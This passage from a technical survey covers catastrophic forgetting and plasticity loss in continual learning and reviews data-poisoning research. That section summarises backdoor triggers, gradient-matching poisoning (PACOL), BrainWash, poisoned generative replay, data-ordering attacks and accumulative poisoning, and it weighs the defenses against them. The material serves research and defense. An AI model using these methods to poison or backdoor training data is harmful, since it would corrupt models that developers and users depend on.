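Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, had already found signs of this in standard continual learning methods. They defined the heterogeneity of a sequence as the sum of the dissimilarities between consecutive tasks, which they measured using vectors that record which parts of a pretrained network each task depends on. When they compared different orders of the same tasks, the final error rate had little or no correlation with heterogeneity, and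 in some cases a negative correlation, although one would expect more heterogeneous sequences to be harder. The total complexity of the tasks, calculated from the same vectors, did predict the error.

The final error rate reflects both forgetting and how hard the tasks are to learn, so part of its correlation with complexity is unsurprising. The result on heterogeneity is more informative because it compares the same tasks in different orders. It suggests that large jumps between tasks do not, on average, make a sequence worse. But a correlation over sampled sequences is weak evidence about rare ones.

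### Thousands of tasks in a row

Plasticity loss usually takes longer to appear than forgetting, so experiments on it need long task sequences. Dohare and colleagues found the fall from 89% to 77% accuracy on a benchmark they call Continual ImageNet. It uses 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each task is to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and the classes form about half a million possible pairs. For each task, they trained the network for 250 passes over 1,200 images and tested it on 200 new ones. Because they drew the pairs at random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy means that the network had become worse at learning.

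They reset the network's output weights at the start of each task. The linear model they used for comparison has no other weights, so it started every task from scratch and could not lose plasticity. After 2,000 tasks, the network with the largest of the three step sizes they plotted had become less accurate than the linear model, and with smaller steps it was only slightly more accurate. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the network was still learning a good deal.

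A second benchmark was a version of Permuted MNIST with 800 tasks. Accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily. Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units in each layer lost some within 150 tasks. Changing the task less often did not prevent the decline in accuracy, even when the network saw a million examples between changes.

In their 2024 *Nature* article, Dohare and colleagues also tested a case in which old data remain available. They trained a standard image network on five classes from CIFAR-100 and added five more every 200 passes through the data, until it had all 100. Up to about 40 classes, earlier training gave the network an advantage over one trained from scratch on the same classes. After that it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. This loss is small compared with those in the earlier experiments, but the network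 went through only 20 stages and always had access to the old examples.

Their most severe result involved no change of task. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode and could no longer learn to walk forward efficiently. The floor, the robot and the rewards had not changed. But in reinforcement learning the data depend on the learner's own behavior, so a learner that changes how it acts also changes what it trains on, and can produce a damaging sequence by itself.

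These failures depend on the training method. On Continual ImageNet, a network with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, kept getting better at learning new tasks through at least 5,000 of them. Continual backpropagation did even better. But on Permuted MNIST, Adam, dropout and normalization made the loss of plasticity worse.

The decline on Continual ImageNet was clear in the average over 30 random sequences, but so few runs could easily miss a rare sequence on which performance collapses.

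### Abrupt and gradual change

A much simpler benchmark can reduce a network's training accuracy to chance. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave MNIST images random labels, trained a network until it had memorized them, and then replaced all the labels with new random ones for the next task. The network had four layers of 256 units with layer normalization. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to random guessing after 50 tasks. A new network could easily learn any one of these tasks, so this is close to a complete loss of plasticity for random labelings, even though no attacker selected the labels.

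Like most plasticity benchmarks, this one switches from one task to the next in a single step. Liu and Mou wanted to know how much of the damage comes from the switch itself, so they built versions in which the labels change gradually. The old label first fades into a uniform distribution over all ten digits, and the new label then emerges from it. If an image's label changes from 3 to 7, the target a quarter of the way through is a probability of 55% for the digit 3 and 5% for each of the others. Halfway through, all ten digits have a probability of 10%.

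When Liu and Mou switched tasks suddenly, accuracy dropped substantially after about 20 tasks. Splitting the transition into two steps helped somewhat. With 50 steps, the network kept near-perfect accuracy throughout that test, though they saw a minor loss after about 35 tasks in their main comparison. Lyle and colleagues similarly found that replacing a few random labels at a time does little damage.

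The type of task also matters. When Liu and Mou rearranged the pixels of handwritten characters instead of changing the labels, test accuracy fell by only about ten points over 100 sudden changes. They suggest that a network can reuse some of what it learned when pixels are rearranged, but not when labels are random. How well a remedy works also depends on the task. L2 regularization, which worked well on Continual ImageNet, did not help the small network with random digit labels, but it kept a larger image network near 100% training accuracy on random labels for two harder sets of images.

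Liu and Mou also prove that gradual change can preserve plasticity. They assume that the weights begin close to a minimum of the loss, in a region where the loss curves upward in every direction. Each small change of task then stretches or rotates the loss function slightly, so the minimum moves but does not disappear. If the changes and the gradient steps are small enough, gradient descent follows the minimum from task to task, no matter how much the last task differs from the first.

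The important assumption is that a good solution always remains nearby. The one-unit network from the previous section violates it. If the label of the input 1 falls slowly from 1 to −10, the output follows it only down to zero, because no weights near the old solution give a negative output, and the unit dies there. Gradual change therefore protects the network on some sequences, but an adversary could design a gradual sequence that still makes it fail.

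Liu and Mou argue that real change is usually gradual, citing the word "sick", which has come to mean "cool" while its old meaning is still in use. If so, benchmarks with sudden switches exaggerate how much plasticity a deployed network would lose. Some changes are sudden, such as moving a robot to a new building. An engineer can then make the transition gradual by mixing the two tasks, starting with mostly old examples and raising the share of new ones step by step. This is a temporary form of replay, so it requires keeping the old task's data until the transition is over.

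However, gradual change could preserve plasticity and still make a network forget more, since Li and Hiratani found that placing similar tasks next to each other increases forgetting. Liu and Mou did not test this, because they measured only how well networks learned the current task.

### Language models

Long-run experiments with large language models are rare because they cost too much. Dohare and colleagues estimate that their systematic study needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, and a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Companies also usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so most deployed models are not trained on a long sequence of tasks.

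Liu and Mou ran two small-scale language experiments. They kept only the first transformer block of T5-small, a pretrained language model, and trained it on a sequence of artificial tasks. In one experiment, each task was to memorize pairs of random letter strings, and the model became steadily worse at memorizing new pairs. In the other, each task was to learn a new cipher, in which each output letter depends on the current input letter and the one before it. The cipher tasks test whether the model can still find a rule and apply it to new text.

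Liu and Mou scored the model on each cipher with BLEU2, which measures how many of its words and word pairs match the correct answer. With sudden switches between ciphers, the score on new text began to fall after about 12 ciphers and had dropped to 20% after 50. It remained stable when they mixed each cipher into the next in 50 steps. Spectral regularization and shrink-and-perturb also preserved the model's ability to learn, while L2 regularization and resetting inactive units did not. Resetting had moderately helped image networks, but Liu and Mou cite earlier work suggesting that it suits transformers poorly because their units rarely become completely inactive.

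Such tasks are much harsher than what an engineer would normally teach a language model, since each random cipher makes the previous one useless. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, a language model lost only a little plasticity on a more natural sequence. But that sequence had only three tasks, and Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear over just a few tasks. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows what would happen to a large model after hundreds of realistic updates.

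The collapse of the walking robot is relevant because developers also use PPO to train language models on human feedback. In both cases the model learns from data that its own behavior helps to produce. But the comparison is loose, because the robot's network was small and started from random weights, while a language model has already learned from a large body of text.

Pretraining may change how easily a model forgets. Bell and Lawrence cite work in which pretrained networks settled in flatter minima and forgot somewhat less. But Peng and colleagues conjecture that pretraining makes a network more responsive in the few directions that matter most to what it has learned, and less responsive in all others. Fine-tuning could then work with small weight changes, but those changes would fall in the directions where old knowledge is most fragile. Their alignment experiments used networks without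 pretraining, so the conjecture still needs to be tested on a pretrained language model.

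## Poisoning attacks on forgetting and on plasticity

Ordinary training on new data tends to change the weights that old tasks depend on. An attacker who can alter the data can do more damage, and may not have to break into a system to do it, because many models learn from text and images collected from the internet. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than $60.

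In most attacks on forgetting, the learner first learns some tasks on clean data. The attacker then alters the data of a later task, and training on that data lowers the learner's accuracy on the old tasks. In this section, forgetting means a drop in accuracy.

### Hidden triggers

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a backdoor, a pattern that makes a network misclassify any input containing it. Their attacker can change training and test images but has no access to the model. In four later tasks of Permuted MNIST, the researchers put a small gray square in the corner of 1% of the training images and gave those images a false label.

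The network still classified 98% of clean images from the first task correctly. When half of the test images carried the gray square, accuracy fell to 69%, which implies about 39% on the images with the square. On Split MNIST, poisoning only the last task did as much harm as poisoning four. EWC did not protect the network, because its penalty preserves the link between the square and the false label along with everything else the network has learned. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) extended the attack to other regularization-based methods and to generative replay.

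The network's accuracy on clean images did not fall, so by the usual measure there was no forgetting, although Umer and colleagues describe the result that way. The attacker must also be able to alter the inputs after training.

### Noise that erases an old task

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) made networks fail on clean images. Their attacker has the current model and the training data of every task, and adds faint noise to the newest task's images without changing any labels. A second network learns to generate the noise by simulating how the learner would update on the noisy images and adjusting the noise to raise the loss on one chosen old task. A penalty on changes to the learner's other outputs keeps the damage from spreading.

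They attacked EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), another regularization-based method. On Permuted MNIST, accuracy on the targeted task fell from 90–96% to 52–60%. Accuracy on the other old tasks fell by at most about five points, and accuracy on the newest task stayed near 96%. Random noise did far less harm. The attack had less effect on Split MNIST, partly because accuracy on the first task had already dropped below 50% without it.

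Han and colleagues argue that the victim would not notice, since regularization-based methods keep no old data to test on. But an engineer using such a method could still keep a few hundred held-out images per task for testing, unless privacy rules forbid it, and that would be enough to reveal a drop of 30 points.

Liu and Ditzler needed to alter only a small share of the new data. They started from label flipping, in which the attacker adds images from an old task to a later one with wrong labels. This is effective but fairly easy to spot. Their own method, PACOL, achieves some of the same effect with correct labels. It relies on the fact that a training example affects the weights only through its gradient. The attacker changes images from the new task slightly, until

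$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x'_{\text{new}},\,y_{\text{new}})\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{old}},\,y_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $x'_{\text{new}}$ is the altered image and $y_{\text{new}}$ its correct label. A training step on the altered image then moves the weights much as a step on a mislabeled old image would.

The experiments covered three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the old task's data. A gray-box attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, and trains a substitute model on other samples of the old task. A black-box attacker also has such samples but doesn't know the architecture. In each case, the attacker poisoned the last two of five tasks to damage performance on the first.

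The table shows accuracy on the old task under attack, after training on all tasks.

| Attack | Learner and data | Altered data | Unattacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | EWC, Permuted MNIST | newest task | 90% | 60% |
| Han and colleagues | SI, Permuted MNIST | newest task | 91% | 52% |
| PACOL, white-box | EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 63% | 56% |
| PACOL, black-box | EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 63% | 60% |
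| Label flipping | EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 63% | 33% |
| PACOL, white-box | generative replay, Split MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 87% | 66% |
| PACOL, black-box | generative replay, Split MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 87% | 64% |
| Label flipping | generative replay, Split MNIST | 5% of two tasks | 87% | 4% |

Label flipping is far more destructive than PACOL. The final accuracy of 4% is worse than guessing, so the network had learned wrong answers to the old task as well as losing the right ones. The wrong labels are too few to explain this by themselves. On rotated MNIST, they make up 5% of two tasks, or about a tenth of the size of the old task, so a network trained on all the data shuffled together would see about ten correct labels for every wrong one. A learner that uses EWC sees the correct labels early and only the wrong ones later. Liu and Ditzler found that label flipping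 does much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training.

Some of PACOL's effects are small. With 1% of the data poisoned, the white-box attack lowered EWC's accuracy on rotated MNIST from 63% to 60%, which is within the margin of error. Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than regularization, because flipping 1% of the labels cut its accuracy on rotated MNIST from 93% to 50% but barely affected EWC. However, the two learners used different networks, and EWC forgot much more than generative replay even without an attack.

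### An attack without the old data

All of these attacks on clean images require data from the old task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement. Its attacker has the current model and the latest task's data, but no earlier data, and does not know which continual learning method the victim uses.

The attack first uses the trained network to generate substitutes for the old data. It starts from arbitrary images and changes them until the network confidently assigns them to the old classes, while keeping them smooth and statistically similar to the images the network trained on. It then searches for noise to add to the new task's images so that a network trained on them does as badly as possible on the substitutes. An exact search would have to simulate the whole training run for every candidate noise pattern, so the attack simulates only one training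 step at a time.

The attack caused about 29 points of forgetting against EWC on CIFAR-100 with reconstructed images, as much as with real images from the old tasks. Keeping the data private therefore does not protect a learner if the attacker has access to the model.

Abbasi and colleagues divided three image datasets into 10 or 20 tasks and attacked five regularization-based methods: EWC, memory aware synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWALK), and the newer AFEC and ANCL. The next table gives backward transfer in percentage points, averaged over all old tasks. Both the attack noise and the random noise may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

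| Learner and data | Clean | Random noise | BrainWash | Accuracy on the newest task, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −29.1 | 68%, 26% |
| ANCL, CIFAR-100 | −0.1 | −3.6 | −30.4 | 82%, 44% |
| RWALK, CIFAR-100 | −6.0 | −25.5 | −21.6 | 70%, 54% |
| MAS, miniImageNet | −6.7 | −18.8 | −38.4 | 55%, 16% |
| AFEC, tinyImageNet | −1.3 | −13.5 | −27.8 | 52%, 15% |

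In most cases the attack caused at least twice as much forgetting as random noise. For RWALK on CIFAR-100 it caused less, so the damage there came from noisy images in general, not from the attack's choice of noise. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attack on EWC in the first row caused 12.6 points of forgetting, while random noise caused no more than clean data did.

The attacks in the table also ruin accuracy on the newest task, which the victim can easily check. A "cautious" version tries to preserve that accuracy but causes less forgetting. With the larger noise limit on CIFAR-100, EWC's forgetting was 24.7 points instead of 29.1, and its accuracy on the newest task still fell to 42%, a drop that an attentive engineer would probably notice.

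The published version of *BrainWash* reports that the attack also degrades methods that replay stored examples.

### Poisoning what a generator remembers

In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) poison the data that the learner's generator learns to imitate, so that generative replay promotes forgetting. Their attacker can alter a small share of the current task's data but cannot access the replayed examples or the weights of the classifier or generator, so it trains its own substitutes for both networks. It must also act without knowing any later task.

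The attack has to preserve accuracy on the current task, because poor accuracy would arouse suspicion while the original data are still available. Flipping labels does not preserve it. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels on Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onward.

They therefore gave each mislabeled image its own computed trigger. The classifier learns the wrong label only for images that carry a trigger, so it remains accurate on clean ones. The generator stores a compressed version of the data, which tends to lose these irregular triggers but keep the wrong labels. During later tasks, it replays clean-looking images with the wrong labels, and the classifier learns to misclassify images from the old task. Unlike the backdoor of Umer and colleagues, this attack does not require changing the test images.

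A generator that reproduced its data exactly would keep the triggers and so protect the learner. Kang and colleagues found that generators easily reproduce simple triggers, even shapes in random colors at random positions, so they needed triggers that depend on the image. They report that the attack increased forgetting on four standard datasets while accuracy on the current task stayed high.

### Changing only the order

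An attacker may be able to control the order of the data without changing any of it. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) show how much such an attacker can do in ordinary training, where a network sees the same dataset many times and the engineer assumes the order is random. They point out that engineers rarely check this. The attack code could be in the storage system, the operating system or the software that samples the data.

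Order matters because each batch changes the weights from which the next one starts. Suppose one batch pulls a weight halfway toward 0 and another pulls it halfway toward 1. A weight that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.625 if the pull toward 0 comes first, and at 0.375 if it comes last. For $N$ batches with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ and a small step size $\eta$, the weights after one pass are approximately

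$$\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The first sum is the same in every order. The double sum depends on which batches come earlier, so the attacker tries to find an order in which it hinders learning.

Calculating this term directly would take a lot of computation, so the attacker instead records the data during the first pass and trains a separate small network on them. The attacker then ranks the data by that network's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, for example from low loss to high. This requires no access to the victim's model. One version of the attack only rearranges whole batches, while another also regroups the examples within them. For each version, the table gives the victim's best test accuracy at any point in training under the worst of the four orders.

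| Data | Random order | Batches rearranged | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| AG News articles | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

Rearranging the batches did not stop the image networks from fitting more than 99% of their training examples, but they generalized less well to new images. Regrouping the examples did much more damage. The image networks in the last column reached their best accuracy during the first pass, when the attacker was still only recording, and then stayed near random guessing for almost all of the remaining passes. A batch of examples with similar losses is not a representative sample of the data, so ordinary training becomes a rapid succession of small, dissimilar tasks. Shumailov and colleagues report that a single pass in a harmful order can undo all the progress made so far.

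If the attacker can also repeat some examples and leave out others, it can plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labeled data. As in PACOL, it looks for examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91% of the time for an attacker with access to the model and 68% for one without, compared with 99% when the attacker could alter the images. Suitable examples are easier to find in larger datasets, so an attacker who only selects examples from a large dataset may have almost as much power as one who designs them.

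These experiments are relevant to the guarantees for random task orders because the attacker controls the random draw while the training procedure looks unchanged from the outside. However, they did not involve a continual learner.

### Damage in a single step

Models that learn from a live data stream can also be poisoned, because they update as the data arrive and nobody can review all the data beforehand. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) describes an attack with two phases. In the accumulative phase, the attacker slightly alters a series of batches based on the model's current state. These batches do little visible harm but make the model far more sensitive to one later batch. When that trigger batch arrives, accuracy collapses in a single update, before a monitoring system can intervene. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*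 (2023) notes that spreading the effect over many model states lets the attacker avoid conspicuous changes to any one batch.

A model with two weights, $f(x)=awx$, shows how sensitivity can grow without any change in the outputs. With $a=w=1$ the model outputs $x$, and it does the same with $a=100$ and $w=0.01$. Now train each version for one step of size 0.01 on the input 1 with the label 0. The balanced model's output for this input falls from 1 to 0.98. The other model's output falls from 1 to about −99, because the gradient for its small weight is proportional to its large one. A test of accuracy before this step could not tell the two models apart. (Training data alone would not drive this tiny model from the first state to the second, whereas the attack of Pang and colleagues finds data that make a real network more sensitive.)

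An accumulative attack and the slow rotation that makes a linear learner forget almost everything are both hard to notice. Regular tests on old tasks would reveal the rotation in time because its damage builds up gradually, but under an accumulative attack the test results would look normal until the last step.

Liu and Ditzler note that work on poisoning data streams has generally assumed that all the data come from one unchanging distribution, so its results also do not carry over directly to learners that move from task to task. Two 2026 studies of continual learners alter the data but not the order of tasks. One is the theoretical work by Hu and Duan, and the other is the first to target plasticity.

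### Attacks on learning new tasks

Kluss and Bunzel (2026) say in *Catastrophic Learning* that they know of no earlier attack on the plasticity of continual learners. They use the term "learning blockers" for poisoned data that interfere with learning a current or future task. In their example, a cancer detection system must learn new types of cancer as researchers discover them, and an attacker who tampers with one batch of data prevents the system from learning the next type.

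Each task has a single class, and the learner must tell all classes apart at test time. The attacker can alter all the training data of one task and knows at least one label from another. Two of the six attacks need no knowledge of the model. The other four change images slightly by following the gradient of a copy of the model, so the attacker needs access to the model and its training method, or a good imitation of them.

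Kluss and Bunzel attacked three learners:

- iCaRL stores representative images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose stored images it resembles most on average.
- ER-ACE also replays stored images, but separates the loss on old data from the loss on new data so that the newest class does not dominate.
- DER adds a new feature extractor (the part of the network that turns images into useful features) for every task and freezes the old ones.

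They used all three on Split-CIFAR10, always attacking through two consecutive tasks. On MNIST, they used only iCaRL and tried many pairs of tasks. They report 4,480 runs, although the entries in their table add up to 4,500. Half of the runs were unattacked, for comparison.

The table shows the effect on test accuracy for the targeted task, compared with an unattacked run.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on the targeted task |
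|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | gives an earlier task's images the targeted task's label | MNIST: down by up to 62 points. CIFAR-10: down by up to 40 points for DER, and strongly down for the others except on one class |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | replaces an earlier task's images with the targeted task's images but keeps the old label | MNIST: down by up to 60 points. CIFAR-10: no loss for DER, some loss for the others |
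| Attraction-Coincident | moves the targeted task's own images toward an earlier label | CIFAR-10: near zero for all three learners |
| Repulsion-Coincident | moves the targeted task's own images away from an earlier label | CIFAR-10: near zero for all three learners, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | moves an earlier task's images toward the targeted label | CIFAR-10: no change for DER. ER-ACE slightly worse in five of eight cases and over 20 points better in one. iCaRL better in five and worse in three |
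| Repulsion-Preceding | moves an earlier task's images away from the targeted label | CIFAR-10: down by up to 10 points in some cases, up in others |

In the Label-Exchange attack, the network might first learn to label images of twos as nines, and later receive real nines. These labels are compatible, since a network could label both digits as nines. But iCaRL represents each class by one average, and the average of twos and nines may not resemble either digit. This could explain why iCaRL did so badly on MNIST, though Kluss and Bunzel did not test it. The attack lowered accuracy for every pair of tasks, however far apart they were.

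The labels conflict in the Full-Tensor-Exchange attack, where the same kind of image is labelled first as a two and later as a nine. On MNIST, this attack did the most harm when the attacker poisoned the first task and targeted the last, and little harm when the two tasks were close together in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, it also increased forgetting of the poisoned task by up to about 25 points.

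The four gradient-based attacks altered fewer than half of a task's 5,000 images on average, and a person would hardly notice the changes. Two of them had a strong effect because they corrupt the images used to train the network on the targeted task. The other two leave the targeted task's data clean and are meant to prepare the network to fail on that task, which would be a more direct attack on plasticity. Their effects on the targeted task were mixed and mostly small. They did more harm to the task whose data they poisoned, where accuracy fell by up to 70 points in the Repulsion-Preceding attack.

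### Why the network has not stopped learning

Kluss and Bunzel targeted only one task at a time. They did not then train the attacked network on a series of clean new tasks, or on clean data for the task it had failed to learn. The near-zero accuracy therefore does not establish a complete loss of plasticity, because the damage may not extend to other tasks or last.

Their tests also used clean images, although two of the attacks corrupted the training images for the targeted task. A network can fit the corrupted images perfectly and still fail on clean ones. They did not train a new network on the same corrupted images for comparison. If it had failed too, that would suggest the data caused the failure, rather than the state of the old network.

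The results for DER support this reading. DER adds a new feature extractor for each task, so it always has fresh parameters to train. Its unattacked accuracy was above 80%, but it also fell to near zero when the attacker perturbed the targeted task's own images. Dead or duplicate units from earlier training cannot explain a failure in newly added parts of the network. When the attacker perturbed only the preceding task, DER's accuracy on the targeted task was unchanged in one attack and fell in only half the cases in the other.

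The experiments also used only ten classes from each of two small image datasets, always in ascending order of their labels, because Kluss and Bunzel did not have time to vary the order. Some classes reacted very differently from others, so a different order could change which attacks succeed. The ten repetitions of each experiment shared one random seed and differed only through small irregularities in the software, so they give little evidence of how the results would vary with other starting weights.

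### Filters and other defenses

Liu and Ditzler tested four filters that remove suspicious training examples. One removes the examples farthest from the center of their class. The other three are standard outlier detection methods. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data, an isolation forest flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags examples in sparse regions. The attacker had poisoned 1% of one task, and each filter could remove up to 5% of the data.

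On a subset of rotated digits, the distance filter caught 98% of the flipped labels but only 8% of PACOL's altered images. Removing 5% of the data at random would catch 5% of them. The one-class SVM did best against PACOL on these digits, catching 18%. On CIFAR-10 the same SVM caught 58% of PACOL's images when it examined the network's internal features instead of the pixels, while the other three filters caught less than 5%. No filter worked well in every case. These percentages are the share of poisoned examples removed, not the accuracy restored.

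Label flipping was thus both the most destructive attack and the easiest to filter. On the digits, an attacker could have avoided the distance filter only by giving up most of that damage.

Another possible defense is stronger regularization, which should reduce the effect of poisoned data by limiting how much the learner changes. When Abbasi and colleagues strengthened EWC's penalty, the attack's effect fell only slightly, and the learner's overall performance was seriously harmed.

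Kang and colleagues tried neural cleansing, which searches a trained network for hidden triggers and repairs it. It easily handled fixed triggers but could hardly detect those that varied with the image. Pang and colleagues tested anomaly detectors and gradient clipping against accumulative poisoning, and report that their attack bypassed these defenses better than other poisoning attacks did. The accumulative phase consists of many ordinary-looking updates, so there is little for clipping to remove.

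Filters can't detect attacks that only change the order of the data, because every example is genuine. An engineer could instead choose the random order in advance and check that the data arrive in that order. Kluss and Bunzel tested no defenses. They cite detectors for altered images but note that adapting these to poison aimed at a future task is an open problem.

### How close the attacks come to the worst case

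Attackers have pushed accuracy on a single old task about as low as it can go. Label flipping reduced a learner with generative replay to 4% accuracy on the first task of Split MNIST, but the learner kept most of its accuracy on the other tasks, so forgetting averaged over all tasks was much lower. The theorems on maximal forgetting don't cover this case, because they assume that one model can solve every task, and the flipped labels contradict the correct ones.

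Among the attacks that keep every label correct, the cautious version of BrainWash caused the largest average forgetting, 39.8 points for MAS on miniImageNet. Without an attack, MAS reached 55% accuracy on the newest task. If it had learned the earlier tasks about equally well, the attack would have left it with roughly 15% on them. That would be close to complete forgetting, since guessing gives 10%, although random noise alone accounted for almost half of the forgetting. The same noise limit led to only about 15 points of forgetting for ANCL on the same data, so the MAS result does not show that other learners would do as badly.

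These attacks poison one to four tasks in sequences of at most 20, whereas the theoretical attacker who makes a linear learner forget almost everything designs hundreds or thousands of tasks. BrainWash did not become more effective later in training. When Abbasi and colleagues poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th task, forgetting was 17, 15 and 14 points respectively. None of the attackers tried to build up damage through a long series of tasks that each look harmless, so these experiments do not show how badly a deep network would do on such a series.

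The attacks on plasticity are much farther from the theoretical worst case. Liu and Mou came closer without an attacker, when 50 tasks with random labels reduced a network's training accuracy to chance. To test whether an attacker can do as much damage or more, researchers would have to poison a series of tasks, train the network on clean new ones, and compare it with a newly initialized network.

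## What can be guaranteed on typical data and against hostile data

Every guarantee about a continual learner holds for some set of task sequences. The set may contain one benchmark order, most random orders, all data of a certain kind, or anything an attacker can send. An attacker can look for the worst sequence in the set or violate the assumption that defines it, so a strong guarantee on typical data may be worth little on hostile data. The theorems below define forgetting as a rise in loss, while the experiments report accuracy.

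### Testing a few orders

Testing a learner on one fixed task order, such as the usual order of Split MNIST, measures only its performance on that order. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluations of class-incremental learning typically use three to five random class sequences and publish the mean and standard deviation.

They measured what a random sample of three task sequences misses by training each method on every possible sequence in a small problem. Six classes, taught in three tasks of two, can be arranged into 90 sequences. They compared the lowest final accuracy across all 90 with the lowest in the sample. They also tried one easy, one hard and one random sequence, and picked the easy and hard ones by the similarity of the class names.

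| Method and data | Lowest of all 90 | Lowest of 3 random | Lowest of 3 with similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 12.5% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | 36.3% | 43.0% | 38.5% |
| MEMO, CIFAR-100 | 21.8% | 36.5% | 35.7% |
| CODA-Prompt, ImageNet-R | 18.7% | 39.0% | 21.9% |
| RanPAC, CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |

On its worst sequence, EWC scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes, although the random sample suggested 26%. RanPAC, which classifies images by their features in a pretrained network, hardly depended on the order. The similarity search found EWC's worst sequence exactly but missed MEMO's by 14 points. The search needs only the names of the classes, so an attacker could run it without access to the model.

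Lai and colleagues usually found lower final accuracy when neighboring tasks were dissimilar, but Bell and Lawrence found less forgetting. The results are hard to compare because Lai and colleagues also changed which classes shared a task, and they measured final accuracy instead of forgetting.

Complete testing soon becomes impossible. Ten fixed tasks have 3,628,800 orders. Suppose an engineer tests 100 random orders and the learner passes every time. If a share $p$ of all orders is ruinous, the chance of missing every one of them is

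$$(1-p)^{100}\approx e^{-100p}$$

which is 5% when $p$ is about 2.95%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore leaves room for about 107,000 ruinous orders, and an attacker needs only one. To have a 95% chance of finding a single ruinous order, the engineer would have to test 95% of them all, or about 3.4 million.

Average accuracy is much easier to test than worst-case accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 185 random orders are enough to estimate the mean accuracy to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, however many tasks there are. For 100 classes, Lai and colleagues give a stricter condition than necessary, which requires about 20,000 orders. Testing more random orders quickly improves the estimate of the average but provides little information about the worst order.

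The guarantees for linear regression in random order have the same limit, since they too bound only an average over orders.

### Guarantees for data of a certain kind

A theorem can cover infinitely many task sequences if it assumes something about the data. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove such a theorem for plain gradient descent, with no added mechanism to prevent forgetting. Their network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs, and training changes only the weights into that layer. In each task, examples with one label cluster around two opposite points, $\mu_+$ and $-\mu_+$, and examples with the other label cluster around $\mu_-$ and $-\mu_-$, so no linear classifier can separate the two labels. The clusters of different tasks lie in perpendicular directions.

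Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $m$ the number of hidden units, $n$ the number of examples in each later task, $\eta$ the step size and $T$ the number of steps per task. After $K$ tasks, leaving out constants and most logarithms, the training loss on an earlier task has risen by at most

$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K}}{d\sqrt{n}}+\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}+\frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

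where $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is a power of the logarithm of $d$.

The term with $n$ comes from the randomness of the later samples, so more data on new tasks means less forgetting of old ones. The same happened in the paper's experiments on MNIST. The term with $m$ falls as the network gets wider. The middle term does not depend on $n$ or $m$, and becomes small only when the inputs have many dimensions.

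The theorem requires about $d^2K$ examples per task and $d^8K^4$ hidden units to learn all $K$ tasks with little forgetting. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so $d^8$ is about $10^{23}$. The theorem thus shows that gradient descent alone can avoid forgetting, but at that input size the proof covers only networks far wider than anyone could build.

An adversary would break the assumption of perpendicular clusters. In slides under the same title, Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) drop it and give a formula for general data. Apart from an error that shrinks as the network gets wider, each later example with input $x$ and label $y=\pm1$ affects an old input $x_{\text{old}}$ in proportion to

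$$y\,(x^\top x_{\text{old}})^2$$

New inputs that are perpendicular to the old ones have no effect. In the random clusters, noise causes small overlaps with different signs that mostly cancel, which is why more examples help. An attacker can instead choose inputs that lie along the old ones and give them all the same label, so that the overlaps don't cancel.

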